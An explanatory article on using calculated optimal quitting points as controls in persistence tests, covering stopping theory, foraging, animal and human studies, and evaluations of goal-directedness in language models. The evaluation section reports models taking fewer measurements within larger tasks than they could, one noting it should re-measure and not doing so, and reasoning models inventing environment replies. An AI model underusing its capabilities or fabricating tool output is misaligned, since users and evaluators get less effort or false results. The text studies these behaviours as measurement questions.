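# Calculated quitting points as controls in tests of AI persistence

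## Why does a test of persistence need a calculated quitting point?

A persistence test measures how long a person, an animal or a computer program keeps working at a task before giving up. Psychologists use such tests to gauge motivation, and AI researchers have adopted them to judge whether a system pursues a goal or merely reacts to its input. But giving up is sometimes the best choice. Someone who badly wants a prize will still stop trying once the chance of winning is too low or another try takes too much effort.

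A calculated quitting point is when an agent that maximizes expected reward would quit, given the payoffs and probabilities in the task. The experimenter uses it as a control by comparing it with when the tested agent actually quits. An agent here is anything that chooses between actions, such as a rat, a student or a language model that operates software. Expected reward is the average reward, weighted by probability, so a 0.3 chance of winning 10 has an expected reward of 3.

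### Persistence as a sign of a goal

The link between striving and purpose is old. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist William McDougall, in *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, listed persistent striving as the first mark that separates the behaviour of living things from mechanical movement. In his account, an obstacle makes a creature strive harder, and the creature stops only when it reaches its goal. Taken literally, this leaves no room for a creature that quits because the goal is no longer worth the effort.

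Philosophers of biology have kept a more careful version of the criterion. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, follow earlier philosophers in treating persistence as one of two signature properties of goal-directed systems. Their example is a homing torpedo that turns back towards its target ship after a passing pod of whales draws it off course. Persistence in this sense means returning to course after a disturbance, which is not quite the same as trying again after a failure. They measure it as the degree to which the system moves towards the goal more often than random motion would. The other property, plasticity, is the ability to reach the goal from various starting distances, and they measure it against a perfectly goal-directed system that takes the straight path. This work therefore already measures behaviour against a calculated standard, but neither standard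 includes the option of abandoning the target for something better, an option the torpedo lacks.

Recent writing on AI has adopted the criterion. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* calls persistence under disturbance a classical test of directedness and pairs it with adaptation, in which a system may change its goals as well as its actions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scoring scheme from Chiappetta and Mahari's protocol for estimating how intentional an AI system's behaviour is. The scheme assigns level 0 to a system that abandons tasks immediately and level 1 to one that persists for two or three steps. Its designers intend the levels as thresholds for managing risk, so a mistaken score could have practical consequences. Yet the descriptions of these two levels do not mention whether the abandoned task was worth continuing.

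Adults and older children infer how motivated a person is from the effort the person puts in, according to the McGovern Institute's *How badly do you want something* (2017), and even babies do something similar. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed infants an agent that reached two goals equally often but with different amounts of effort. The infants then expected the agent to prefer the goal that had taken more effort, a preference that success rates could not explain because they were equal. The result held in three experiments, which conveyed effort through the height, width or steepness of an obstacle. This is the best case for treating effort as evidence of value, and it depends on the effort being visible.

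### Two other reasons to quit

Suppose each try at a task uses 1 point and success earns 10. Agent A has a 0.3 chance of success on each try, agent B has a 0.05 chance, and failures do not change these chances. A try earns A 3 points on average, more than the 1 it uses, so A should keep trying until it succeeds or has no tries left. B should never start, because a try earns it only 0.5 points on average. An observer who counted tries would rank A as far more persistent than B, although both value success at 10 points.

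The count could even rank A and B in the wrong order. A try at a 0.3 chance is worth making for anyone who values the prize above 3.33, while a try at a 0.05 chance is worth making only for someone who values it above 20. If A valued the prize at 4 and B valued it at 19, A would still keep trying and B would still decline, even though B would value the prize almost five times as highly.

The capability confound is that an agent may quit because it is unlikely to succeed. For this reason, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object to studies that equate goal-directedness with performance. They argue that performance is more a measure of what a system can do, and that its willingness to use its abilities is better evidence of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*,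 are much more sceptical about measuring goals at all, but they agree that a measure must separate being directed towards a goal from being able to reach it. Small children seem to make this distinction. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, in *Psychological Science*, studied how toddlers judge two agents who both refuse to help. The toddlers preferred the more competent agent but inferred that the less competent one was nicer. Refusing to help counts much more against an agent who could have helped easily than against one who would have struggled.

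The other confound is cost sensitivity. Suppose A's skill and its valuation of the prize stay the same, but the cost of a try rises from 1 to 4. Each try still brings in 3 but now costs 4, so A should quit.

This can happen even when each try is nominally free, because much of what an agent gives up by persisting is opportunity cost, the reward it could have earned elsewhere with the same time or budget. If each try takes a minute, and A could earn 4 a minute at other work, then each try has an opportunity cost of 4. *Disordered Decision Making* (Morris, O'Callaghan and Le Heron, 2022), a review of apathy and impulsivity in Huntington's disease, describes persistence as repeatedly deciding whether the goal is still worth it. Its example is a child on a long walk towards a promised ice cream. If an ice cream stall turns up around the next corner, the original destination may no longer be worth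 the walk, even though the child wants ice cream as much as before.

Morris and colleagues also point out that questionnaires for apathy and impulsivity both include lack of perseverance as an item. A clinician who knows only that a patient gives up easily cannot tell whether the patient is apathetic or impulsive.

Animal researchers have long used progressive-ratio schedules, in which an animal must make more and more responses for each further reward. The breakpoint is the number of responses in the last round the animal completes. *Role of laterodorsal tegmentum projections to nucleus accumbens in reward-related behaviors*, a rodent study, calls the breakpoint "a direct measure of motivation". *Validation and optimisation of a touchscreen progressive ratio test of motivation* (Hailwood, Heath and colleagues, 2018) gives reasons both to trust the breakpoint and to be careful with it. The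 study tested 24 rats that had to touch a screen for food, half on a schedule that required 1, 5, 9 and then 13 touches, and half on one that rose exponentially. Giving three pellets per reward instead of one raised the breakpoint, and giving free food beforehand lowered responding, as one would expect if the breakpoint tracks how much the rat values the food.

A drug that blocks dopamine receptors also suppressed the rats' performance. But at the higher dose, rats on the linear schedule also visited the food tray and touched blank parts of the screen less often, so some of the drop may reflect lower activity rather than a weaker appetite. Sessions ended after 45 minutes, or earlier if a rat made no response for three minutes. With three-pellet rewards, 14 of the 24 rats were still responding when time ran out, compared with 7 with one pellet. For those rats, the breakpoint marks only where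 the session stopped, and how much further they would have gone is unknown.

Even a clean breakpoint cannot show whether a rat quit at the right moment, because the experimenter doesn't know how many touches a pellet is worth to the rat. The breakpoint can serve as an estimate of that number only if the experimenter assumes that the rat quits when the next pellet is no longer worth the touches it requires. The infants in the experiment by Liu and colleagues had to make a similar assumption, that the agent weighs effort against reward. An experimenter cannot infer from a single quitting time both how much an agent values a reward and how well it acts on that value, and must know or assume one to infer the other.

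### Scoring against the optimum

In the control, the experimenter sets the reward for success, the amount deducted for each try and the reward for quitting, all in the same unit. She also sets the time budget, which is the number of steps, calls or tokens (the word fragments that language models process) or the clock time available for a run. She also needs the chance of success at each stage, including how a failure changes that chance.

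These figures give the continuation value, which is the expected reward from carrying on and acting optimally afterwards. The optimal quit point is the first moment or state at which quitting yields at least as much expected reward as continuing optimally. An agent that maximizes the stated reward would stop there, and its behaviour is the normative baseline against which others are compared. The point is easy to find in the example, but the calculation is harder when the chances change along the way or when a try brings information as well as a possible prize.

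The score is a signed gap, the actual quitting time minus the optimal one. Suppose A and B each have twenty tries, and both stop after six failures. By a raw count, they are equally persistent. But A should have used all twenty tries if necessary, so its gap is −14, which is early quitting (stopping before the optimal quit point). B should not have started, so its gap is +6, which is over-persistence (continuing past the optimal quit point). If B had declined to start, its gap would have been zero, so stopping with tries left is not by itself early quitting.

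The results need to show the sign of each gap, because an average can hide it. The average of A's gap and B's gap is −4, which suggests slightly early quitting in both cases and describes neither accurately. An agent that quits good prospects too early and bad ones too late could have an average gap of zero.

A test also needs to convert a gap in tries into reward. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses by stopping when it did instead of at the optimal quitting point. If A stops with fourteen tries left, it loses about 6.6 in expected reward. If it stops with four left, it loses about 5.1. The longer gap is three and a half times the shorter one, but the regret is only about a third larger because A would probably have succeeded within the first few of the tries it gave up.

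The quitting point must be calculated from the success rate that the agent under test can achieve, which makes it a capability-conditioned baseline. If the experimenter instead used the success rate of an expert who nearly always wins, B's sensible refusal would count as quitting twenty tries too early. Everitt and colleagues apply the same principle to language models. Their measure compares what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by making full use of its capabilities, so a weak model can score as fully goal-directed on a task it does not solve perfectly.

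The control fails on some tasks, however well the experimenter measures ability. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that contains none. No route is better than any other, so random wandering is indistinguishable from a determined search. A persistence test has the same problem when attempts carry no penalty and success is impossible. The agent earns the same whether it quits at once or continues to the end of the budget, so its regret is zero either way. An informative task must reduce the agent's reward both for quitting too soon and for continuing too long, preferably by enough that the agent has reason to care about the difference.

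A fair baseline must also use the chances of success given the evidence available to the agent. In the anagram persistence test, which Everitt and colleagues cite as a measure of human motivation, people try to make words out of given letters, and sometimes no word exists. An experimenter who knows that a puzzle is insoluble could call every second spent on it wasted, but the participant cannot yet know this and may have good reason to keep looking. Even with a fair baseline, the agent may misjudge its chances. If B wrongly believed its chance to be 0.3, it would persist too long without valuing the prize any more than A does. Morris and colleagues describe a related error about alternatives. Someone who doesn't notice that a better activity is available may stick with a poor one, and a low estimate of what the surroundings offer can also reduce a person's vigour and lead them to give up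 too soon. The control removes differences in real ability and real price from the comparison, but mistaken beliefs about either can still affect the gap between the agent's behaviour and the baseline.

"Normative" here means best for the stated reward and does not imply moral approval. If a task rewarded an agent for guessing other people's passwords, the normative baseline would be to keep guessing as long as the next guess was expected to increase the agent's net reward. An agent that refused on principle would score as an early quitter, even though most people would approve of its refusal.

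The stated reward may also not be the one that motivates the agent. Everitt and colleagues note that people and animals always trade an explicit goal off against background goals such as saving energy, and that developers may have trained a language model to keep its answers short. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a score for goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits the system, and that a goal can nearly always be specified more finely than the experimenter has done. For example, a tennis player who abandons a long match may be quitting too early if the goal is to win, but at the right time if the goal is to win within a set number of minutes.

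## How is the best time to quit calculated?

Agents A and B in the earlier example had simple quitting points because a failure left their chances unchanged. In most tasks, a failure changes the agent's situation. It may be a sign that the task is impossible, or it may use up time that the agent needs for something else. The agent should still quit as soon as the value of stopping is at least the continuation value, but the continuation value is harder to calculate.

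The continuation value covers the best plan for everything that could follow, not just the next try. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter in a text on optimal stopping from UCLA's mathematics department, gives an example. Stopping now pays 1, stopping after one more step pays 0, stopping after two steps pays 2, and stopping any later pays nothing. A person who looks only one step ahead would compare 1 with 0, stop, and miss the 2. A programmer who has to install software before she can attempt a repair is in a similar position, because the installation earns nothing by itself.

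### Working backwards from the last decision

Backward induction calculates the continuation value by starting at the end of the task, where there is no future left to consider, and working back to the present. Suppose agent A, with its 0.3 chance of winning 10 points, has three tries. The last try is worth 2 points on average after its cost of 1, and quitting is worth nothing, so A should make the try. With two tries left, the next one is again worth 2, and there is a 0.7 chance that it fails and A still has the last try, also worth 2. Two tries are therefore worth 2 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.4. By the same reasoning, three are worth 2 + 0.7 × 3.4 = 4.38.

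At every stage, the calculation keeps the better of two options:

value now = the larger of (a) the reward for quitting now, and (b) the expected net reward from the next step plus the expected value of the situation that follows it.

The optimal quit point is the first situation in which (a) is at least as large as (b). If they are equal, quitting and continuing are equally good, so the rule for breaking ties can change the gap between an agent's quitting time and the optimal one, but not the regret.

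*Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer, 2025) applies this equation to telephone sales. At each moment, the decision maker either waits or quits. The paper suggests setting the cost of waiting to the opportunity cost, which is the revenue the salesperson could expect from spending that time on another call.

Their problem also shows when exact calculation becomes impractical. Backward induction needs a value for every situation, or state, the agent could be in. For A, the state is just the number of tries left, but for a sales call it is the whole transcript so far, and the number of possible transcripts grows exponentially with their length. According to the UCLA chapter, if the whole history matters, even twenty stages with ten possible observations at each would be too many for a computer to work through.

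Manzoor and his co-authors therefore look back at recorded calls, infer when quitting would have been best, and train a language model to make the same decision from the transcript. When the model could quit 60 or 90 seconds into a call, it kept 130 of the 132 sales in the held-out test calls and reduced total call time by 36%. The model's rule is much more efficient than the salespeople's decisions, but it may not be optimal. The decisions inferred in hindsight would also be an unfair baseline for a persistence test, because they depend on outcomes that nobody knew during the call. A test designer can avoid the whole problem by choosing a task with few states.

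A shortcut is to compare stopping now with taking exactly one more step and then stopping. According to *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, if taking the extra step is better, continuing is optimal, because at least one way of continuing is better than stopping. If stopping now is better, the agent may still be wrong to stop, as with the payoffs of 1, 0 and 2. But stopping is right if it would remain the better option in this comparison at every later step, whatever happened.

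The chapter proves this by backward induction. If stopping is the better choice at the last decision, then reaching that decision is worth only as much as stopping there. The decision before it therefore also reduces to a one-step comparison, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier decision back to the present. Tasks without a deadline need further conditions, which are met if the prize has an upper limit and the costs only add up.

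### Why a constant chance gives no quitting point partway

Suppose an agent knows its chance of success on each try, the chance never changes, and the agent has no deadline and nothing else to do. If the first try is worth making and fails, the second is worth making too, because the chance, prize and cost are the same. Quitting would not recover what the agent spent on the first try. *Applications. Markov Models*, another chapter of the UCLA text, makes this argument about a house seller who pays for each offer and cannot return to one she has turned down. After rejecting an offer, she is in the same position as at the start.

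The agent should therefore either try until it succeeds or never start. If each try succeeds with probability p, the agent needs 1/p tries on average, so its expected score is the prize minus the points deducted per try divided by p. This is 10 − 1/0.3, or about 6.67 points, for A, and 10 − 1/0.05, or −10 points, for B.

The same holds when time is continuous. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* describes an angler who pays for time at a fixed rate and whose chance of a catch stays constant or falls over time. She should stop once the number of fish left, multiplied by the current rate at which each fish gets caught, is no more than what she pays per unit of time. If there is one fish and the catch rate is constant, she should either fish until she catches it or not start. If the catch rate falls over time, it may be reasonable to start and then give up before catching the fish.

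A task with a constant, known chance of success can therefore test whether an agent starts and continues when it should, but it has no correct point for quitting partway. Such a point exists only if something changes as the attempts go on. Each of the three examples below illustrates one such change, using invented figures.

### Illustration 1: a puzzle that may be impossible

A puzzle has a 0.5 chance of being solvable. Each try takes 1 point off the agent's score, and solving the puzzle adds 20. If the puzzle is solvable, agent C has a 0.3 chance of success on each try and agent D has a 0.6 chance.

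Each failure is evidence that the puzzle is impossible. Bayes' rule gives the way to update a probability on new evidence. Under this rule, each of C's failures multiplies the odds that the puzzle is solvable by 0.7, which is C's chance of failing at a solvable puzzle. The odds start at 1 to 1 and fall to 0.7 to 1 after one failure and 0.49 to 1 after two. For D, the multiplier is 0.4. To find out whether another try is worthwhile, the experimenter multiplies the updated probability that the puzzle is solvable by the agent's chance of solving a solvable puzzle on one try, and then by the prize of 20. The agent should continue as long as the result is more than 1.

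| Failures so far | C: chance that the puzzle is solvable | C: expected prize from the next try | D: chance that the puzzle is solvable | D: expected prize from the next try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 2.47 | 0.29 | 3.43 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.97 | 0.14 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 1.53 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 1.16 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

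C should quit after five failures and D after three. D is more capable and would probably have solved a solvable puzzle by then, so its failures are stronger evidence that the puzzle is unsolvable.

The one-step comparison is enough here because once another try is not worth its cost, no later try will be. A failure can only lower the expected prize from the next try, and a success ends the task.

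As an agent's ability increases, the best number of tries first rises and then falls. An agent with a 0.1 chance on a solvable puzzle should not start, because its first try would win 1 point on average, which only offsets the 1 point deducted for trying. An agent with a 0.12 chance should quit after three failures, as should D, which is five times as able. An agent that always solves solvable puzzles should quit after one failure. An experimenter therefore cannot tell without doing the calculation whether a more able agent should quit earlier or later.

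If C stopped at D's quitting point of three failures, its expected reward from the whole task would drop from about 4.43 to 3.98.

*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* describes a similar problem about proofreading. The proofreader pays for each reading and for each misprint that remains at the end, and has a fixed chance of spotting each remaining misprint on every reading. Under a standard assumption about how the number of misprints varies, the best number of readings depends only on the expected number of misprints, the chance of spotting one, and the two costs. Suppose the text has ten misprints on average and a reading costs as much as one missed misprint. A proofreader who spots 30% of the remaining misprints each time should read the text four times, while one who spots 60% should stop after two readings because fewer misprints are left to find.

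The quitting point for the puzzle also depends on what the agent believes at the start. If C initially thought the puzzle had a 0.9 chance of being solvable, it should quit after eleven failures rather than five. If the agent is not told the initial probability, the test cannot distinguish an agent that persists too long from one that started out more optimistic and updated correctly.

### Illustration 2: a deadline and a fallback

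Suppose an agent has a 0.2 chance of completing a task at each step, for a reward of 10. At any time, the agent can leave for a fallback task, which takes three steps and always gives a reward of 6. Leaving is final, success on either task ends the run, and steps carry no penalty except the time they use.

With one step left, the agent can only try the main task, which is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. With two steps left, trying is worth 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. With three left, staying on the main task is worth 2 + 0.8 × 3.6 = 4.88, but the agent still has just enough time for the fallback, which is worth 6, so it should leave. With four left, it can try once more and still take the fallback if it fails, which is worth 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8. This is better than leaving at once for 6, and trying again is better whenever more than three steps are left.

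The agent should quit with exactly three steps left, so each step added to the budget moves the quitting point one step later. With a budget of ten steps, it should spend up to seven on the main task, and with twenty, up to seventeen. An agent that always quits after seven failures would quit at the best time with the shorter budget but ten steps too early with the longer one. Quitting early has no benefit, because the fallback gives the same reward whether the agent starts it with three steps left or thirteen.

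If the fallback is worth only 4, the agent should never leave for it, because staying is worth 4.88 with three steps left and even more with additional time. The one-step shortcut favours the fallback with three steps left because it counts only the value of one more try, which is 2, and ignores the option to keep trying after that. An experimenter who relied on the shortcut would wrongly conclude that an agent that stayed had persisted too long.

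Comparing the average reward per step would not help much either. The original fallback pays 6 over three steps, or 2 per step, and each try at the main task also wins 2 on average, but the fallback is better by more than a point when three steps remain. The agent can win the main prize only once, so a second or third try has value only if the earlier ones fail.

Here the more capable agent should persist for longer, the opposite of the comparison between C and D. An agent with a 0.3 chance of success per step would earn 6.57 on average from the last three steps, which is more than the fallback of 6, so it should work on the main task to the end. An agent with a 0.2 chance should leave for the fallback.

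### Illustration 3: waiting for one reward after another

In this example, the agent waits in each round for a reward of 10. The reward arrives after 2 seconds in half of the rounds and after 30 seconds in the other half. The agent can give up at any moment, but it is not told in advance which kind of round it is in. The next round begins 2 seconds after the agent receives the reward or gives up.

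If 2 seconds have passed without a reward, the agent is certain to get one if it waits another 28 seconds. In a single round with nothing else to do, it should wait. But when there are many rounds, waiting those 28 seconds delays all the later rewards.

*Maximizing the Rate of Return*, the UCLA chapter on repeated stopping problems, sets out the appropriate measure:

reward rate = expected reward per round ÷ expected time per round.

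An agent that always waits earns 10 points per round. Its rounds last 18 seconds on average (a 2-second gap plus an average delay of 16 seconds), so it earns about 0.56 points per second. An agent that quits just after 2 seconds gets the reward in only half of the rounds, so it earns 5 points per round on average. But its rounds last only 4 seconds, so it earns 1.25 points per second. Over 100 rounds, the agent that waits would earn about 1,000 points in 30 minutes, while the agent that quits would earn about 500 in under 7 minutes and could use the remaining time to earn more.

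The chapter explains that an agent's long-run rate is its total reward divided by its total time. Averaging the rates from each round is a mistake because long rounds take up more of that time. In this example, the mistake would reverse the result. The patient agent earns 2.5 per second in short rounds and about 0.31 in long ones, which average to about 1.41. The agent that quits earns 2.5 and 0, which average to 1.25. Waiting would look better, although it earns less than half as much per second overall than quitting does.

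An agent that maximizes its reward rate behaves as if it lost points every second at the best achievable rate. The chapter calls this rate a "shadow" cost. At 1.25 points per second, waiting another 28 seconds loses 35 points, far more than the reward of 10. A repeated task can therefore be treated as an ordinary stopping problem with a deduction for each second.

The experimenter does not know how much each second is worth until she has found the best policy, so the chapter recommends starting with a guess and improving it. Suppose she starts with 0.3 per second. The long wait then uses time worth 8.4, so waiting seems worthwhile, but always waiting turns out to earn 0.56 per second. At that rate, the long wait uses time worth about 15.6, so the agent should quit. Quitting earns 1.25 per second and is still best at that rate, so the calculation is finished.

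If the long delay is 4 seconds instead of 30, a patient agent's average round lasts 5 seconds and the agent earns 2.0 per second. Quitting just after 2 seconds still earns 1.25 per second, so waiting is better. The two policies earn the same rate when the long delay is 10 seconds. An experimenter can therefore use two versions of the task, one in which the agent should quit and one in which it should wait, to check whether the agent responds to the delays or just tends to be patient or impatient.

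Reward rate is the right measure only if the rounds continue long enough that the end of the session hardly matters. In the last few seconds, there may be no time for another round, so the experimenter has to return to backward induction from the deadline. If a task happens only once, the experimenter needs another way to set the value of time, which might be a stated penalty per step or the value of other work the agent could actually do.

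### Leaving a source that runs down

Each round of the waiting task offers one reward, but many natural sources, such as a bush with caterpillars on it, yield less and less as an animal or person uses them. According to the marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov proposed in 1976, the best time to quit such a source is when its current rate of yield falls to the average rate for the environment, counting the time it takes to find or travel to the next source.

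Stone (2022), in *Knowing when to quit*, derives the theorem using ladybirds that feed on aphids. A ladybird eats the softest parts first, so it gets less and less food per minute. If it spends T minutes finding an aphid and gets E(t) food from eating it for t minutes, its average rate is E(t)/(T + t). Another minute of eating raises this average while the current rate is above it and lowers the average once the current rate falls below it, so the average is highest when the two are equal.

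An animal should therefore stay longer when food is harder to find. The curve that Stone fitted to measurements of feeding ladybirds gives a best feeding time of about 26 minutes after a 10-minute search and 46 minutes after a 40-minute one, though Stone reports about 28 and 50 minutes. The aphids are identical in both cases and the ladybird is equally hungry, so an observer who used feeding time to measure appetite would wrongly conclude that the ladybird was hungrier after the longer search.

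Stone says the feeding times of real ladybird larvae did not match the theorem's predictions very well, and suggests that the penalty for leaving a little early or late may have been too small. His curve supports this. With a 20-minute search, the best feeding time is about 35 minutes, but leaving ten minutes earlier or later reduces the average rate by only 2% or 3%. A poor match in such a task is therefore weak evidence of how well an animal makes decisions. An experimenter who wants to detect mistakes should choose a source whose yield falls more sharply.

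*Maximizing the Rate of Return* works through a similar problem with a factory machine. The machine is expected to make 3 items on the first day, and its expected output falls by a tenth each day until the owner has it overhauled. An overhaul takes a day and costs the equivalent of one item. (The chapter prints a daily factor of 0.5, but its results fit 0.9.) The owner earns the most per day, about 1.88 items, by running the machine for five days and overhauling it on the sixth. The machine is still expected to make about 1.97 items on the fifth day, slightly above that average, but it would make only 1.77 on a sixth.

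The theorem assumes, among other things, that the yield does not recover, and the waiting task violates this assumption. When the long delay is 4 seconds, an agent still waiting just after 2 seconds should stay, because the reward is about to arrive. A simple reading of the theorem would have the agent leave at that point in both versions, because the current yield is zero.

*Normative theory of patch foraging decisions* (Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady, 2020) points out another assumption, that the animal already knows the average rate for its environment. A newcomer has to learn this rate by visiting several sources, and it may leave the early ones at the wrong time even if it reasons perfectly. The paper also considers animals that do not know how rich their current source is. Suppose a rich patch yields two items a minute, a poor one yields one, and neither runs down. Each item found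 doubles the odds that the patch is rich, and each minute without food reduces the odds to about 37% of what they were. The forager should leave once the odds fall below a threshold, and if it finds a rich patch, its best plan is to stay for good.

When patches run down and their quality is very uncertain, even an ideal forager tends to stay longer in poor patches and leave rich ones earlier than the theorem would recommend to someone who knew the yields. Nolting, Hinkelman and Brassil, in *A Spatially Explicit Analogue of Charnov's Marginal Value Theorem*, treat departures from the theorem as a sign that an animal is foraging suboptimally and that other factors must be influencing it. That inference holds only if the animal has the information the theorem assumes. Otherwise, the experimenter has to calculate the quitting point from the evidence available to the animal, as in the example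 of the puzzle that may be impossible.

The theorem also assumes that there is always another fresh source. If the whole environment runs down and the forager may have to return to patches it has already used, Kilpatrick and colleagues find that it can clear the environment fastest by trying to empty each patch before leaving. By the theorem's standard, this would look like severe over-persistence, but it saves the forager from travelling to the same patch twice.

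## What have tests of goal-directedness in language models counted as persistence?

These calculations all require a penalty for continuing, but Everitt and colleagues gave language models tasks with a clear aim and no penalty for effort. Their main score corrects for differences in ability, but the two simpler measures of persistence they compare it with do not. They ran the models in March and April 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

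They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They score it as a fraction:

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) ÷ (full-use return − random return)

The return is the total reward from a task, averaged over many runs. The random return is what an agent earns by picking its actions at random. The full-use return is what the tested model would earn if it fully used its capabilities. A score of 1 means the model did as well as it could, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated its capabilities.

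Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of four blocks, whose heights are random between 5 and 10 cm. Two blocks picked at random have a combined height of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest have 17 cm. If the model's measuring errors would limit it to an average of 16.8 cm at best, and it averages 16.5 cm, its score is its improvement over random picking divided by the largest improvement possible with those errors. That is 1.5 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.83. Compared with a perfect builder, it would score only 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75, because that comparison also penalizes errors it cannot avoid.

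Even Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this method could in theory deal with some of their awkward cases, such as a stone that supposedly craves cheese. The stone cannot move, so its full-use return equals its random return and the denominator is zero. The stone therefore gets no score, which is better than calling it perfectly goal-directed.

### Inferring ability from smaller tasks

The tasks take place in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, which the model reads about and acts on through text. Measuring a block gives its true height plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of that height. The instructions mention the noise, suggest repeated measurements and set no limit on their number. There are four main tasks:

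- **Information Gathering:** measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them.
- **Cognitive Effort:** given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible. The model only has to name the division.
- **Plan and Execute:** solve the same problem and build the towers. One action in five goes wrong at random, and one reply in five includes an irrelevant Wikipedia excerpt.
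- **Combined Task:** do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

Everitt and colleagues also tested the component skills separately. In the Height Estimation subtask, for example, the model measures one block as often as it likes and then submits an estimate. To find the full-use return for Information Gathering, they simulated the model measuring every block as accurately as it had measured the single block in Height Estimation. The simulation adds an error drawn from the model's Height Estimation results to each true block height from a run, then picks the two blocks that appear tallest. The true height of that pair is the simulated return, which the researchers averaged over 10,000 simulations. For the other tasks, the simulation also includes the model's errors in listing, comparing, choosing and building towers.

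*GDM paper*, a forum post about the study, points out that this works only if performance on the whole task follows mathematically from performance on its parts. A more serious problem for measuring persistence is that each model decided when to stop measuring in the Height Estimation subtask. A model that always stopped after two readings, in both the subtask and the main task, could score close to 1, because the simulation would treat its hasty estimates as the best it could do. Everitt and colleagues assume that short subtasks require less goal-directedness than long ones. Their score can therefore detect a model that tries less hard when a job is part of a larger one, but can miss a model that stops early everywhere.

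### What the models did

The study covered eight models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash from Google DeepMind; GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI; and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Each model ran 30 times on every task and subtask with each number of blocks. The researchers also tried "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, but these often invented the environment's replies.

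No model appeared fully goal-directed on Information Gathering or the Combined Task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close that the researchers could not rule it out for them. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run of the Combined Task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

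Taking fewer measurements is sometimes reasonable. In a run of Information Gathering, the same model measured all four blocks once, measured the two that looked tallest three more times each, and built the best possible tower. More readings of the shorter blocks would probably have been a waste. Everitt and colleagues recognize that models could justifiably measure less if they still arranged the blocks optimally, but most models did not arrange them optimally.

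The score also differed from performance on the task. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but the two leading models still scored very high because they built towers about as well in that task as in the separate building test. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o got lower scores because they were nearly perfect in the building test but no better than the other models on Plan and Execute.

One alternative explanation is that models get worse as the text they have to keep track of grows longer. The researchers tested this by leading the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length was not the whole explanation, although Gemini 1.5 Flash struggled with some longer conversations. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them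 worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of its estimated capability.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. *GDM paper* criticizes the test for leaving little room for higher scores, since Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 already score over 95% and even GPT-4 scores over 70%. Both points can be true, but the lack of room means that these tasks could not show whether newer models are more goal-directed.

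In a later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, find its way across a grid to a goal square. They compared its moves with the shortest route and found that the moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and more cluttered. They warned that such failures may reflect limited ability, and also examined the model's internal activity for signs of a map and a plan. But the model had no option to quit. A run ended when the model reached the goal or had made one and a half times the shortest possible number of moves, a limit they chose to filter out runs in which the model was stuck going back and forth.

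### Counting measurements and rebuilt towers

Everitt and colleagues checked their main score against two measures closer to ordinary persistence tests. One is the number of measurements a model takes in the Height Estimation subtask, which they liken to a progressive-ratio task.

*Understanding Motivation with the Progressive Ratio Task* (Chen, Breitborde and colleagues, 2021) describes a human version of that task. Participants repeatedly pick the larger of two numbers. The first 50 cents takes 6 correct answers, the next takes 12, and the seventh takes 500. Participants can quit at any time and move on to a series that pays 25 cents per set, and then to one that pays 10. Anyone who finished all three series would make 1,454 correct choices for $5.95. As with the rats, the researchers don't know how much work a reward is worth to each participant. Chen and colleagues also note that the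 breakpoint depends on how steeply the work increases, which has nothing to do with motivation.

In the block version, each reading takes the same effort as the last but improves the estimate by less. The instructions set no penalty for taking a reading and no value for a more accurate answer. If accuracy is all that matters, another reading is always worth taking. But the researchers discarded runs that did not finish within a limit, usually around 100 steps, so a model that kept measuring indefinitely would have been missing from the results instead of ranking first.

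The other measure is the Falling Tower task. The model has to stack 15 blocks, but the tower collapses at a height the researchers set in advance. The model then reads that strong winds caused the collapse and chooses whether to stop or start over. Its score is the greatest height it reaches. In one published run, an older version of GPT-4 quit after its tower collapsed at five blocks, on the grounds that "constructing a tower may not be feasible at this time". In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro's tower collapsed at 11 blocks. The model wrote that it was determined and stacked all 15 on its second attempt.

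Gemini's choice turned out better, but the message about the wind gave both models reason to expect another collapse. GPT-4 may have been just as motivated to finish the tower but expected worse weather. Deducting points for each action would also have affected the two models differently. A full rebuild takes at least 28 actions, which would lose 2.8 points if each block of height earned 1 point and each action lost 0.1. If a failed attempt used all 28 actions and gained nothing, GPT-4, with ten points to gain, should have started over if its chance of finishing was above 0.28. Gemini had only four points to gain, so it would have needed a chance above 0.7.

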